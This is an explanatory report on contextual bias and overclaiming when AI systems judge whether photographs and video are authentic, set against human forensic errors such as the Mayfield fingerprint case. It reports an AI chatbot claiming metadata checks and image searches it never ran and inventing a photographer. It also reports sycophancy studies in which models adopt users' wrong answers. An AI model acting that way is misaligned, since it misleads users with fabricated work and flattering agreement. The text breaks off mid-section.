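# Contextual bias and overclaiming when AI systems judge whether evidence is authentic

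## What an authenticity examination asks, and what AI systems are asked to do

In an authenticity examination, an examiner tries to establish whether an *item* (a photograph, video, recording or document) is what someone presents it as. Courts have relied on forensic examiners for such judgements for more than a century. Members of the public, journalists and investigators now ask AI systems the same question, usually in the words "is this real?". An *AI examiner* here means any AI system that someone asks to judge whether an item is authentic. Competent forensic examiners have long made mistakes, often because they knew things about the case that they did not need to know, or because they stated a conclusion more strongly than their findings allowed. Whether an AI examiner makes the same mistakes depends a good deal on what kind of system it is and what it receives.

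In March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. A user of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether a photograph of the scene was real. Grok answered several times that the photograph, which was genuine, was AI-generated. Someone also posted a genuine video of the fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. When another user asked Grok about the video, Grok answered that it showed firefighters in Tel Aviv. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported both exchanges in *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

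### The questions inside "is this real?"

Grok's two answers were wrong about different things. "Is this real?" can mean at least four questions:

1. Did a camera record this, or did software generate it?
2. Has anyone altered it since?
3. Does it show what the caption claims?
4. Who made it, when, and with what device?

Grok answered the first question incorrectly for the photograph and the third incorrectly for the video. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, after arsonists attacked Jewish charity ambulances in Golders Green, London, in March 2026, an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances circulated.

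Forensic guidance separates these questions. The main American text is *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes consensus guidance for forensic laboratories. In it, authentication covers the first two questions and the source of the image, while "What happened?" and "Where is the scene depicted?" belong to image content analysis. SWGDE also separates authentication from file integrity. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can prove that a copy matches the file it came from, but not that the file is authentic. Guidance differs on staging, where someone arranges a scene and then photographs it without altering the image. SWGDE tells examiners to look for staging, while OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a draft from the US committees that develop forensic standards, excludes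 it as a matter of interpreting content.

Tests of chatbots often don't separate these questions. Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to fact-check, and counted 39 major errors in five months. Chatbots called some generated images real and placed some real footage in the wrong country, and a few of the errors had nothing to do with images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had accessed them through a developer channel. Whether or not that objection is fair, the total doesn't measure how well these systems authenticate pictures, because it includes other kinds of error.

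The Tow Center's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, a 2025 test by a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked chatbots separately whether each of ten press photographs was real and where, when and by whom it was taken. The chatbots still mixed up the questions in their reasoning. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it had found no copy in the press. It treated its failure to identify who took the photograph as an answer to whether the photograph was real.

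### What a forensic examiner does

Under SWGDE's guidance, someone, preferably a case manager, first removes from the request whatever the examiner does not need to know. The examiner turns the rest into two competing explanations of the image. After checking that the image is good enough to examine, the examiner makes a working copy and looks at its structure and content. Structure is what the file holds apart from the visible scene, including its format, metadata such as the camera model and editing history, the arrangement of the bytes, and sensor noise. Content includes the direction of the light, the scale of objects, depth of field, breaks in the compression pattern, and the way skin meets skin. The examiner writes down each observation at the time, weighs the observations together, and reports an opinion with its limits. A comparably trained colleague then reviews it.

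One of SWGDE's worked examples concerns a set of images downloaded from the internet. Most have no trace of lossy compression, but one region of one image contains the 8×8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression leaves behind. The lighting direction, scale and depth of field in that region also don't match the rest of the image. The analyst concludes that this image "appears to have been manipulated". In a second example, the police have seized two phones, and the analyst compares the noise pattern in the questioned images with the pattern in test shots from each phone. This comparison can link the images to a phone, but not to the person who used it.

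The examiner's job ends and the court's begins roughly between identifying a phone and identifying who used it. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance from the statutory regulator for England and Wales, sorts the issues in a case into levels. Whether an image generator made a picture is an issue of source. Whether the defendant made it is an issue of activity, which an expert may address if there is enough information to support an opinion. Whether the defendant thereby committed fraud is an issue of offence, which the judge or jury decides. At every level, the expert's role is to assess the strength of the findings, and the court decides what happened after hearing all the other evidence as well.

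### The likelihood ratio

Forensic statisticians express the strength of findings with a pair of *propositions*, two explanations that cannot both be true. For a suspect photograph, proposition 1 might be "an image generator made this" and proposition 2 "a camera took this". The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the findings are under one than under the other:

LR = P(findings | proposition 1) / P(findings | proposition 2)

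The vertical bar reads "given". A ratio of 1 means that the findings are equally probable either way and therefore worthless. To get from the ratio to a belief about the picture, one also needs the odds before the examination:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose a certain texture occurs in 80% of generated images and 2% of camera photographs. Finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. If a picture desk receives one generated image for every hundred photographs, the posterior odds that a picture with this texture is generated are 1/100 × 40 = 0.4, a probability of about 29%. If the picture comes from a social media account that posts the two in equal numbers, the same examination and finding give odds of 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

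This is why an expert cannot go straight from the findings to "it is probably fake". *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) says that the expert can assess the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, but not the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy, or the transposed conditional. The Forensic Science Regulator considers this danger serious enough to supply a standard paragraph for experts' reports, warning readers that strong support for a proposition does not by itself make it more likely than the alternative.

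The choice of propositions matters a great deal. SWGDE's own example, "the image is authentic" against "the image is not authentic", is hard to use as it stands, because the probability of a finding in an inauthentic image depends on what was done to it. A face swap leaves different traces from a wholly generated scene. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five families of manipulation, and an image free of one may still belong to another.

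### What the examiner should not know, and should not claim

The likelihood ratio also gives a test for what an examiner may take into account. *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, from the National Commission on Forensic Science, a former advisory body to the US Department of Justice, calls information task-relevant if it could help the examiner assess either of the two probabilities in the ratio. Anything that bears on neither is *task-irrelevant information*. For a fingerprint, the surface it came from is relevant because a curved surface distorts a print. A confession is irrelevant because, although it makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, it does not change what the suspect's print would look like. For a photograph, it is relevant that the file passed through a messaging service that strips metadata, because a genuine picture would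 then be expected to lack metadata. A user's remark that "this looks fake to me" is task-irrelevant.

SWGDE's guidance partly conflicts with the Commission's test. Its list of "task-relevant issues" includes whether another party had access to the image and the time and skill to manipulate it. Access and time affect how likely tampering is but hardly affect what a tampered picture looks like, so under the Commission's test the examiner should not consider them. Skill is less clear, since a skilled forger leaves fewer traces. Whether a caption is relevant depends on the question. The examiner has to read it to judge whether the picture shows what the caption describes, but it usually doesn't help determine whether a camera took the picture.

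*Contextual bias* occurs when information about a case changes how an examiner reads an item. OSAC's lexicon entry *bias, contextual* also covers how evidence is collected and perceived. In experiments that the Commission cites, fingerprint examiners were less likely to report a match after hearing that the suspect had a solid alibi. The best-known error that researchers attribute partly to bias is the FBI's 2004 identification of an innocent lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* (Hefetz, 2025) discusses it alongside the Dreyfus affair. Grok's answer about Tel Aviv looks like another instance of contextual bias, since it repeated the false caption, but establishing that would require comparing its answers to the same video with and without the caption.

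*Overclaiming* is stating a conclusion more strongly than the examination supports. In an extreme example from the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot was given a screenshot of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. It listed metadata checks and reverse image searches that it had not run, and wrote that they confirmed the picture was taken in Moscow by "John Smith".

A *categorical conclusion* is a flat "authentic" or "fake", with no statement of strength or error rate, such as Grok's verdict on the Glasgow photograph. The Forensic Science Regulator allows categorical opinions in a narrow range of cases, chiefly to exclude a possible source or where no plausible alternative remains, and even then wants the uncertainty stated. A flat "authentic" is especially hard to defend because, as SWGDE acknowledges, someone can manipulate a single still image in ways that current tools may not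 detect. In its draft, OSAC therefore goes no further than support for "no evidence of manipulation", which it says is not definitive.

### Three kinds of AI examiner

A *detector* is a classifier trained for one job. It takes only the item and returns a score. *HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five neural networks each receive the image at a fixed size, between 256 and 448 pixels a side, and a weighted combination of their outputs becomes a "fake" score between 0 and 1. A detector has no text input, so it cannot be given a confession or a hunch, but either can still influence the person who chooses which detector to run and decides what the score means.

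Wu and colleagues point out that if the real and generated images used to train a detector differ in resolution, file format or subject matter, the detector can learn those differences instead of traces of forgery. Most detectors also cover only one kind of manipulation. Li and colleagues warn that a detector may report a manipulation with high confidence on content it was never designed for, such as when a face-manipulation detector is run on a picture with no face. A detector's score is also not a likelihood ratio unless someone has measured how often real and generated images each receive that score.

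A *vision-language model* reads images and text together and answers in words. Chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT are built around such models. They miss some evidence in a picture that a detector can pick up. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* that the component that encodes the picture was designed to capture what a scene means, and cannot perceive low-level traces such as misaligned JPEG blocks or odd noise. If nothing in the scene looks absurd, the model may give a plausible explanation that isn't based on any evidence in the picture.

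An AI system receives the picture along with the caption, the user's suspicion, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation. The item is kept separate from this contextual information only if the user does it. Sometimes the item itself may be missing. OpenAI objected that some prompts in Full Fact's trial contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which leaves it unclear whether the model examined any pixels.

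An *agent* is a model that can take steps on its own, such as searching the web, enlarging part of a picture or running a forensic tool, and use the results to decide what to do next. Tan and colleagues gave theirs 22 tools for examining features such as compression, sensor noise and duplicated regions. In their example, the agent crops a suspicious tiger, runs two tests for repeated JPEG compression and concludes that the tiger was pasted in. The tools give a language model access to traces it cannot detect on its own, but Tan and colleagues found that when a tool is badly chosen, the model treats irrelevant highlights in the tool's output as evidence.

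Agents can also receive other examiners' opinions. In Li and colleagues' system, a separate "auditor" model decides whether each of seven detectors is credible for the given image, and a "judge" model gives the verdict. The judge is instructed to inspect the image first, but it receives the written audit opinions along with the image.

Web search also gives AI systems other people's opinions about the evidence. After Full Fact published its articles, Grok and some Gemini models cited them when correcting several of their own mistakes. This helps a reader who only wants to know the truth about a picture. But under the Commission's test, another examiner's conclusion is task-irrelevant, and anyone who treated the chatbot's answer as a second opinion alongside Full Fact's would be counting the same evidence twice.

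Some products also check for labels that AI generators embed in their output. Google's Gemini app scans videos for SynthID, an invisible watermark added by Google's generators, and combines the result with the model's "own reasoning". Detecting the watermark is strong evidence that Google AI was used, but failing to find it does very little to rule out a generator that doesn't use SynthID. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* acknowledges that heavy alteration can also prevent detection.

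### Who uses them

The largest group of users is the general public. By the summer of 2025, X users were habitually asking "Hey @Grok, is this true?", according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). The research group DFRLab analyzed more than 100,000 posts in which users asked Grok about the first three days of that year's war between Israel and Iran, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Amateur investigators use these systems too. People tracking a man whose whereabouts had been unknown since an official probe began asked Google's AI mode about a picture that appeared to show him in Portugal, and it called the picture authentic. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, whose story NDTV carried, traced the picture to Google's own AI.

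Google was testing a separate verification portal with journalists and media professionals by November 2025, according to PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025). *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google extended its checks across Search, Chrome and its Pixel phones in May 2026.

Forensic laboratories also use AI on other kinds of evidence, for example to estimate how many people contributed to a DNA mixture. Hefetz distinguishes experts who give routine work to a machine but make the judgement themselves, experts who interpret the evidence jointly with it, and experts who defer to its output and stop scrutinising it. Someone who pastes a photograph into a chatbot and accepts the reply is in much the same position as the last group, but lacks the training that might prompt an expert to check the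 answer.

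## How case information misled human examiners

When a forensic examiner makes a mistake, the true answer often stays unknown, so nobody can say which observations were wrong. Brandon Mayfield's case is an exception because Spanish police found the man who had left the fingerprint that the FBI attributed to Mayfield. Investigators could then check each feature the FBI had reported against the finger that left the print. The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, interviewed about 70 people for its inquiry. The first error happened before the examiner knew even Mayfield's name, so prejudice against a Muslim suspect does not explain it.

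### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag containing detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. The bag had a usable fingerprint on it, and the police sent digital images of this print and several others to the FBI through Interpol.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes what happened next. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked features on the print so that a computer could search for it among the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates. Green decided that the fourth was a match and, as was normal in the unit, did not compare the rest. At that point he knew only the candidate's identification number and that the print came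 from a left index finger. He learned Mayfield's name later, when he looked for other copies of the prints.

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, had already told Green that the match looked good. He assigned the verification to John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who confirmed the match on 19 March. Wieners then agreed without fully examining the prints himself. Two other colleagues looked at the prints informally and noticed dissimilarities. Both later said they hadn't had enough time to study them.

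On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Green and Wieners took another look but did not ask why the Spanish disagreed, and two days later the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident". When Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to present the match, the Spanish examiners pointed out that the upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield. Wieners offered an explanation, and the Spanish examiners agreed to look again.

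FBI agents arrested Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, on 6 May. Their affidavit described the match as a "100% identification". On 19 May Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed fingerprint expert, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day the FBI learned that the Spanish police had traced it to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. By then Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised to him and his family, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

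### Reading the unclear print from the clear one

Fingerprint examiners rely largely on small features of the ridges, chiefly the places where a ridge ends or splits in two. Green charted 15 such features that the Madrid print and Mayfield's finger seemed to share. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* reports what investigators found when they later compared the chart with Daoud's prints. Ten of the 15 were at or near real features on Daoud's finger. The two men's fingers happened to be remarkably alike in that area, and this similarity first misled Green. The other five features did not exist. They were blurs and breaks in the Madrid print, and the investigators found little or no reason to call them features unless one had already seen Mayfield's clear print.

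Green also left a partial record of how he read the Madrid print before he saw Mayfield's, because he had marked seven features for the computer search. After the comparison he changed five of them, and every change made his reading of the Madrid print more like Mayfield's print. Four of the five original readings had been correct. The table lists the four features whose type he changed.

| Feature on Green's chart | First reading | Reading after seeing Mayfield's print | Daoud's finger |
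|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ridge splits | ridge ends | ridge splits |
| 5 | ridge splits | ridge ends | ridge ends |
| 12 | ridge splits | ridge ends | ridge splits |
| 13 | ridge ends | ridge splits | ridge ends |

The fifth was an ending ridge that Green moved down by one ridge. He told investigators that during a comparison he does not look back at how he first marked a print, so he never had to explain why his first reading had been wrong. FBI rules did not require him to write down his initial analysis either.

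The investigators called this circular reasoning. It also affected how the examiners judged finer details, such as pores and tiny dots between the ridges. Wieners had considered one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots are visible on one of Mayfield's inked prints and missing from another that the army took on the same day. The examiners counted such details as agreement when they resembled Mayfield's and apparently blamed distortion when they didn't. They also decided that the upper left part of the print came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person, though little evidence supported this.

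Mayfield's inked print was relevant to the task, since comparing two fingerprints requires looking at both. It misled Green because he saw it before committing to a reading of the unclear print, a mistake that sequential unmasking is meant to prevent. An examiner of photographs could make the same mistake by studying the alleged original of a suspect picture before noting what is visible in the suspect picture.

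The computer search made the mistake more likely. A program that searches millions of prints for the most similar ones will find the true source if it is there, but it will also find the strangers' prints that are easiest to mistake for it. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that looked into examiners' errors, told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in that time, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

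### Pressure, colleagues and religion

In June 2004 the FBI asked seven outside fingerprint experts what had gone wrong. Several blamed the pressure of a famous terrorism case and said the verification was "tainted" because the verifier knew Green's result. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which had more time and could study Daoud's prints in detail, did not find enough evidence for either explanation. Green had searched for matches to seven other prints from the same case, under the same pressure, without declaring one. Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, made the same error as Massey.

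Moses's review is a poor test of independence, though, because he evidently knew what the FBI had concluded. In a later presentation he described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Massey refused to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning. Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two had biased his review. He also said he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The investigators recognised that either the first examiners were extraordinarily careful or the verifiers hardly ever refused to confirm an identification. They recommended changes to verification even though they could not show that it had failed in this case.

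The examiners later learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had been the lawyer of a convicted terrorist, and they knew this by the time of the Spanish objection. Wieners conceded that if the print had been matched to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error. The investigators concluded that these facts about Mayfield probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, but less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners. Unlike the inked print, these facts were strictly task-irrelevant.

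### Old fingerprints with a new story

One case cannot show how often such errors happen, or separate the effect of context from the effect of two very similar fingerprints. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, set out to test how context affects working examiners. He discussed the idea with Dave Charlton, who ran the fingerprint laboratory of a British police force. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain that examiners would not change their minds, and urged Dror not to waste his time.

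Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year, but did not know when. For each expert, the researchers retrieved from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in casework in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then gave each expert the pair from his or her old case and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

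One of the five called the pair a match again. Three now called it a definite non-match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

Examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without contextual influence. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who received the same fingerprints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each of the five experts had a 10% chance of changing their mind, four or more would do so in fewer than one in 2,000 such experiments. With a 25% chance, it would still happen in fewer than 2% of them. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment had no comparison group that received old prints with a neutral story, and five years is a long time between judgments.

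It is less clear how far this result applies to everyday casework, because the story the experts heard was unusually strong. It implied that others had already established the correct answer. Later in 2006, Dror and Charlton published a second experiment with milder, more ordinary information, such as that the suspect had confessed. Six experts each judged eight pairs they had judged before, four with such information and four without. They changed 4 of 24 decisions with it and 2 of 24 without it. The difference is in the direction Dror expected, but with numbers this small it could easily be chance.

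### A DNA mixture and a disk image

When a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst has to judge which signals belong to whom, despite DNA analysis's reputation for objectivity. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) studied such a sample from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had accused other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law required corroboration of his testimony, so the prosecution depended heavily on the DNA. The original analysts knew this background and concluded that one of the accused men could not be excluded as a contributor.

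Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who worked in one accredited laboratory and followed the same guidelines. These analysts received the technical details but not the story of the case. One agreed that the man could not be excluded, four found the data inconclusive, and 12 excluded him.

This is good evidence that analysts disagree about mixtures, but weaker evidence of contextual bias. Dror and Hampikian compared the 17 analysts with the few who had handled the original case, rather than with a second group randomly assigned to hear the story. The original analysts may have differed from the 17 in training or method. One of the 17 reached the original conclusion without hearing the story, so the original analysts could have done so too. Dror and Hampikian say only that context "appears to have influenced" the interpretation, and add that it is always hard to draw scientific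 conclusions from real casework.

They also cite exercises in which John Butler, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. Judgement evidently still affects a conclusion when it is expressed as a number. For the same profile, one laboratory calculated a statistic of about 1 in 430,000 and another about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion.

An experiment on digital evidence by Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Dror is much closer to the examination of photographs and recordings. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that they recruited 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries, who all analysed the same disk image, a complete copy of a computer's storage. Some received no background story, while others received one that pointed strongly to guilt, weakly to guilt,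 or to innocence. Examiners whose story pointed to innocence recorded the fewest traces of evidence.

Sunde and Dror assigned different stories to examiners of the same item, which neither the Mayfield inquiry nor the DNA study could do. The groups were small, averaging about 13 people. Examiners who received the same story also disagreed with each other a good deal, and The Justice Gap quotes Sunde and Dror's warning of "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance" in the field.

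A disk holds far more than anyone can read, so an examiner who expects to find little may stop early or never open the relevant folder. A photograph contains less data, but the examiner still chooses which regions to enlarge and which tests to run. An AI agent with 22 forensic tools, like the one described earlier, makes the same choices.

### Why examiners don't notice

Expectation can affect an examination at more than one point. It changed which marks Green accepted as features, and in the disk experiment it changed how much examiners found. It can also shift the *decision criterion*, the point at which an examiner switches from one answer to the other, without changing what the examiner sees. A fingerprint examiner who hears of a confession may see the same eight matching features as before but now think that eight are enough. Dror and colleagues mention both kinds of effect, but we can't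 tell from their five experts' verdicts which one occurred. An expert who changed an earlier match to a non-match may have seen new differences or given more weight to the old ones.

Context affects examiners' judgments most when the evidence is unclear. In an earlier laboratory study by Dror's group, students who saw ambiguous fingerprints in an emotional setting declared more matches than students in a neutral one, but the setting made hardly any difference when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't. An FBI unit chief who examined the Madrid print after the error rated its quality at 2 or 3 out of 10. The DNA sample in Georgia was a mixture, and Dror and Hampikian stress that their result does not apply to a full profile from one person. In authenticity work, the nearest equivalent is probably a small, heavily compressed copy of a picture that has passed through several social media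 accounts, which is also the kind of item people tend to ask chatbots about.

Knowing that case information can bias them does not seem to protect examiners much, because they have no unbiased view of the evidence to compare with their own. Dror's five experts had explicit instructions to disregard the Madrid story, but four changed their decisions anyway. Wieners said in hindsight that his colleagues' opinions had biased him, but at the time he thought he was looking at a good match.

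Examiners are more likely to see bias as a problem in their profession than in their own work. In 2017 Jeff Kukucka, Saul Kassin, Patricia Zapf and Dror published a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. About 71% agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science, 52% said so of their own discipline, and 26% thought it influenced their own judgements. Most also believed that examiners could reduce bias by consciously trying to set expectations aside. The survey measured beliefs, so it cannot show that any particular respondent was wrong, and a few may have had good reason for confidence if their laboratories kept case information from them. But it is unlikely that three quarters of examiners are exempt from a problem that most of them recognise in the profession.

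### What critics dispute

The most obvious objection to this research is that its samples were small, with five fingerprint experts in the 2006 study and six in the one that followed. Dror and colleagues replied that few experts would have qualified, because the researchers needed secret access to each person's old cases. They also argued that even if they had tested ten times as many experts and no more had changed their minds, the share who did would still be about 10% (four out of fifty is 8%). That is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that context can ever sway an expert, but it gives no usable estimate of how often it does.

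Critics also doubt that the experiments resemble real work. In 2008 Lindsay Hall and Emma Player published a test of 70 fingerprint experts at London's Metropolitan Police. All examined the same unclear mark, but some read that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. The two groups' final decisions did not differ reliably. Dror objected that the experts knew they were in an experiment, and he and Hampikian maintain that an invented context affects examiners less than one they believe. The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain every difference in results, because Sunde and Dror's examiners had also signed up for a study and context still affected them. Perhaps the kind of context matters more, since a confession or a colleague's verdict directly suggests which answer is correct, while a violent crime may upset an examiner without suggesting one.

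A more fundamental criticism is that context can influence examiners without making them less accurate. Information unrelated to the marks on an item can still be a good guide to the truth, and an examiner who relies on it will then be right more often. Context may also make examiners more careful. In an experiment published in 2009, fingerprint specialists who verified comparisons after hearing another expert's conclusion gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than specialists who had heard nothing. Novices, by contrast, tended to make errors by following the conclusion they heard. Most experiments on examiners record whether a conclusion changed, which alone does not show whether it became worse.

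The critics are right about this, but the implications depend on who uses the conclusion. Suppose a suspect's confession makes the odds of guilt 9 to 1, and the fingerprint alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they give odds of 90 to 1. If the examiner lets the confession influence the comparison and reports a ratio of 90, someone who has heard no other evidence will reach the correct odds. A jury that has also heard the confession will multiply by 9 again and get 810 to 1. The examiner may well be right about the suspect, but the jury will be far too sure. Someone who tells a chatbot that a picture looks fake, then treats its agreement as independent support, is in the same position as the jury.

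The best answer to the complaint about small samples is a later, larger study that Dror and three colleagues published in 2012. In it, 23 fingerprint examiners made 55,200 comparisons from computer-generated candidate lists as part of their normal casework. The researchers had changed the order of the candidates. Examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a candidate near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down. The computer normally ranks the candidates by how likely they are to match, so the result is directly relevant to anyone who reads a detector's score before looking at a picture.

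A 2019 systematic review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime affected examiners' conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that tested it. All four studies of how examiners used the known sample found an effect, and so did all four in which examiners knew an earlier decision. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and journals may have been more willing to publish positive results than null ones. Still, the known sample and earlier decisions are also the influences most visible in the FBI's handling of the Madrid print. Green reinterpreted the print to fit Mayfield's, and Wieners trusted the colleagues who had already called it a match.

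## How accompanying information changes an AI system's verdict

Users can give a vision-language model the same kinds of information that misled Green and Wieners, such as the supposed original of a suspect picture or the news that somebody else has already called the picture a fake. In many experiments, researchers have kept a picture fixed and changed only the accompanying text.

### How the words reach the model

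A vision-language model converts a picture into a sequence of numerical codes, or tokens, each covering a small patch. It also converts the caption, the question and the earlier conversation into tokens, and one network processes the whole sequence. Unless someone builds in a separate step, the model never reaches a conclusion about what the picture shows before it processes the caption.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) traced part of this process in eleven open models, using pictures that contradict what a model would expect. Evidence about the unexpected object reaches the answer in the second half of the network, through a small set of components called attention heads. When the researchers removed these heads, the models answered from expectation. Blurring the picture also made the models rely more on expectation, much as context swayed Dror's students mainly when the fingerprints were unclear.

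Relying on text is not always a mistake. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares models with an ideal observer, who combines independent pieces of evidence by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR(picture) + log LR(text)

Suppose the picture favours "taken by a camera" by 4 to 1, the text favours "made by an image generator" by 20 to 1, and the prior odds are even. The ideal observer concludes, at odds of 5 to 1, that the picture is generated, although the visual evidence alone favours a camera. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) found that a rule of this kind, with two added parameters for bias, predicts what models do when text and picture conflict. The rule also explains how a model can give more weight to visual evidence and still follow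 the text, since the visual evidence may be weak. *Words or Vision* (2025) had described the same behaviour as "blind faith in text".

Even a model that perfectly combined a caption with the evidence it accompanies would be a poor examiner for a user who has already read the caption. The model's verdict would already reflect the caption, so the user would count it twice. A jury would do the same if it had heard a confession and then relied on an examiner who also knew about it.

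Training also affects the verdict. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to favour agreeable answers, according to the research that *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reviews. Researchers call the resulting tendency to side with the user against the evidence *sycophancy*. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues measured it in five recent models with 462 questions about pictures of clocks, diseased tissue, mathematical figures and people. They repeated the questions that each model had answered correctly on its own, adding a wrong answer from the user in the same message. When the user simply asserted the wrong answer, GPT-5.4-Mini adopted it 79% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 60% and Gemini 3 Flash 31%. Citing an authority or other people's opinions usually had less effect than the bare assertion.

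The models' written reasoning changed along with their answers. On the mathematical questions, Islam and colleagues restored a model's original reasoning and let it answer again, which corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers. They did not vary the training, so the experiment does not establish that ratings cause the sycophancy. People sometimes give in to this kind of pressure too, but they seem to resist it better than models do. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people who watched a video and read a confident, expert-sounding false statement about it rejected the statement about 90% of the time, well above the rate of any model tested.

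A chatbot that searches the web takes in still more text, including other people's verdicts on the picture. Text can also arrive inside the picture, for example in a screenshot of a social media post with its caption and comments. *GradeTrap* (2026) gave models images of a student's answer alongside a conflicting answer from a classmate, a teacher or an official key. The conflicting answer shifted the models' answers even though the models were instructed to ignore it. Removing the caption from the prompt therefore doesn't help if it is still visible in the screenshot.

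### What detectors respond to instead

A detector of AI-generated images receives no caption, but the file format can still bias its verdict. The real photographs in its training data are usually JPEGs and the generated images are usually PNGs, so it can label a real photograph as generated because it is a PNG.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) tested detectors in a way that separates format from authenticity in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* They took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 public collections, 7,200 in all, and prepared each image in four versions: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP, and one that imitates three rounds of reposting on social media. They then tested detectors on all 16 pairings of a real-image version with a generated-image version. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated image a higher "fake" score than a random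 real one. Guessing gives 50%.

If a detector responds only to traces of generation, it should matter little whether the real images are in JPEG and the generated ones in WebP, or the reverse. But for eight of the ten trained detectors, swapping the formats changed the AUC by between 5.7 and 35.7 points on average. NPR, the detector with the largest change, had an AUC of 13.2% in its worst combination, which means it gave the real image the higher "fake" score in almost nine out of ten pairs of real and generated images.

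Xu and colleagues designed the test alongside their own detector, which scored best overall. But a competing detector, CuRe, showed the smallest change from swapping formats, 0.6 points, so sensitivity to format is evidently avoidable. The direction of the effect also differed between detectors, so a picture desk cannot correct for it by assuming, for example, that PNG files always look more suspicious than they should.

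An AI system that judges authenticity by file format is relying on the fact that forgeries usually arrive in certain formats. That pattern may hold for a while, but anyone can convert a file to another format in a few seconds. This reliance differs somewhat from the contextual bias of the fingerprint examiners, because it doesn't involve a story about the case.

### Describing the picture before reading the text

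*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on when a model should receive accompanying text. Each of its 998 cases has a picture, a question about the picture and a sentence of text. Half the pictures are ordinary photographs, and the other 499 show scenes that defy common sense. For these 499, when the sentence is false, it describes what one would normally expect to see. For example, the false sentence for a picture of a snowman in a desert might mention a cactus.

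The models had to answer questions about what odd, AI-generated pictures showed. A model earned full marks for reporting the content correctly and did not have to judge whether any picture was authentic.

Lai and Huang tested six models in seven conditions:

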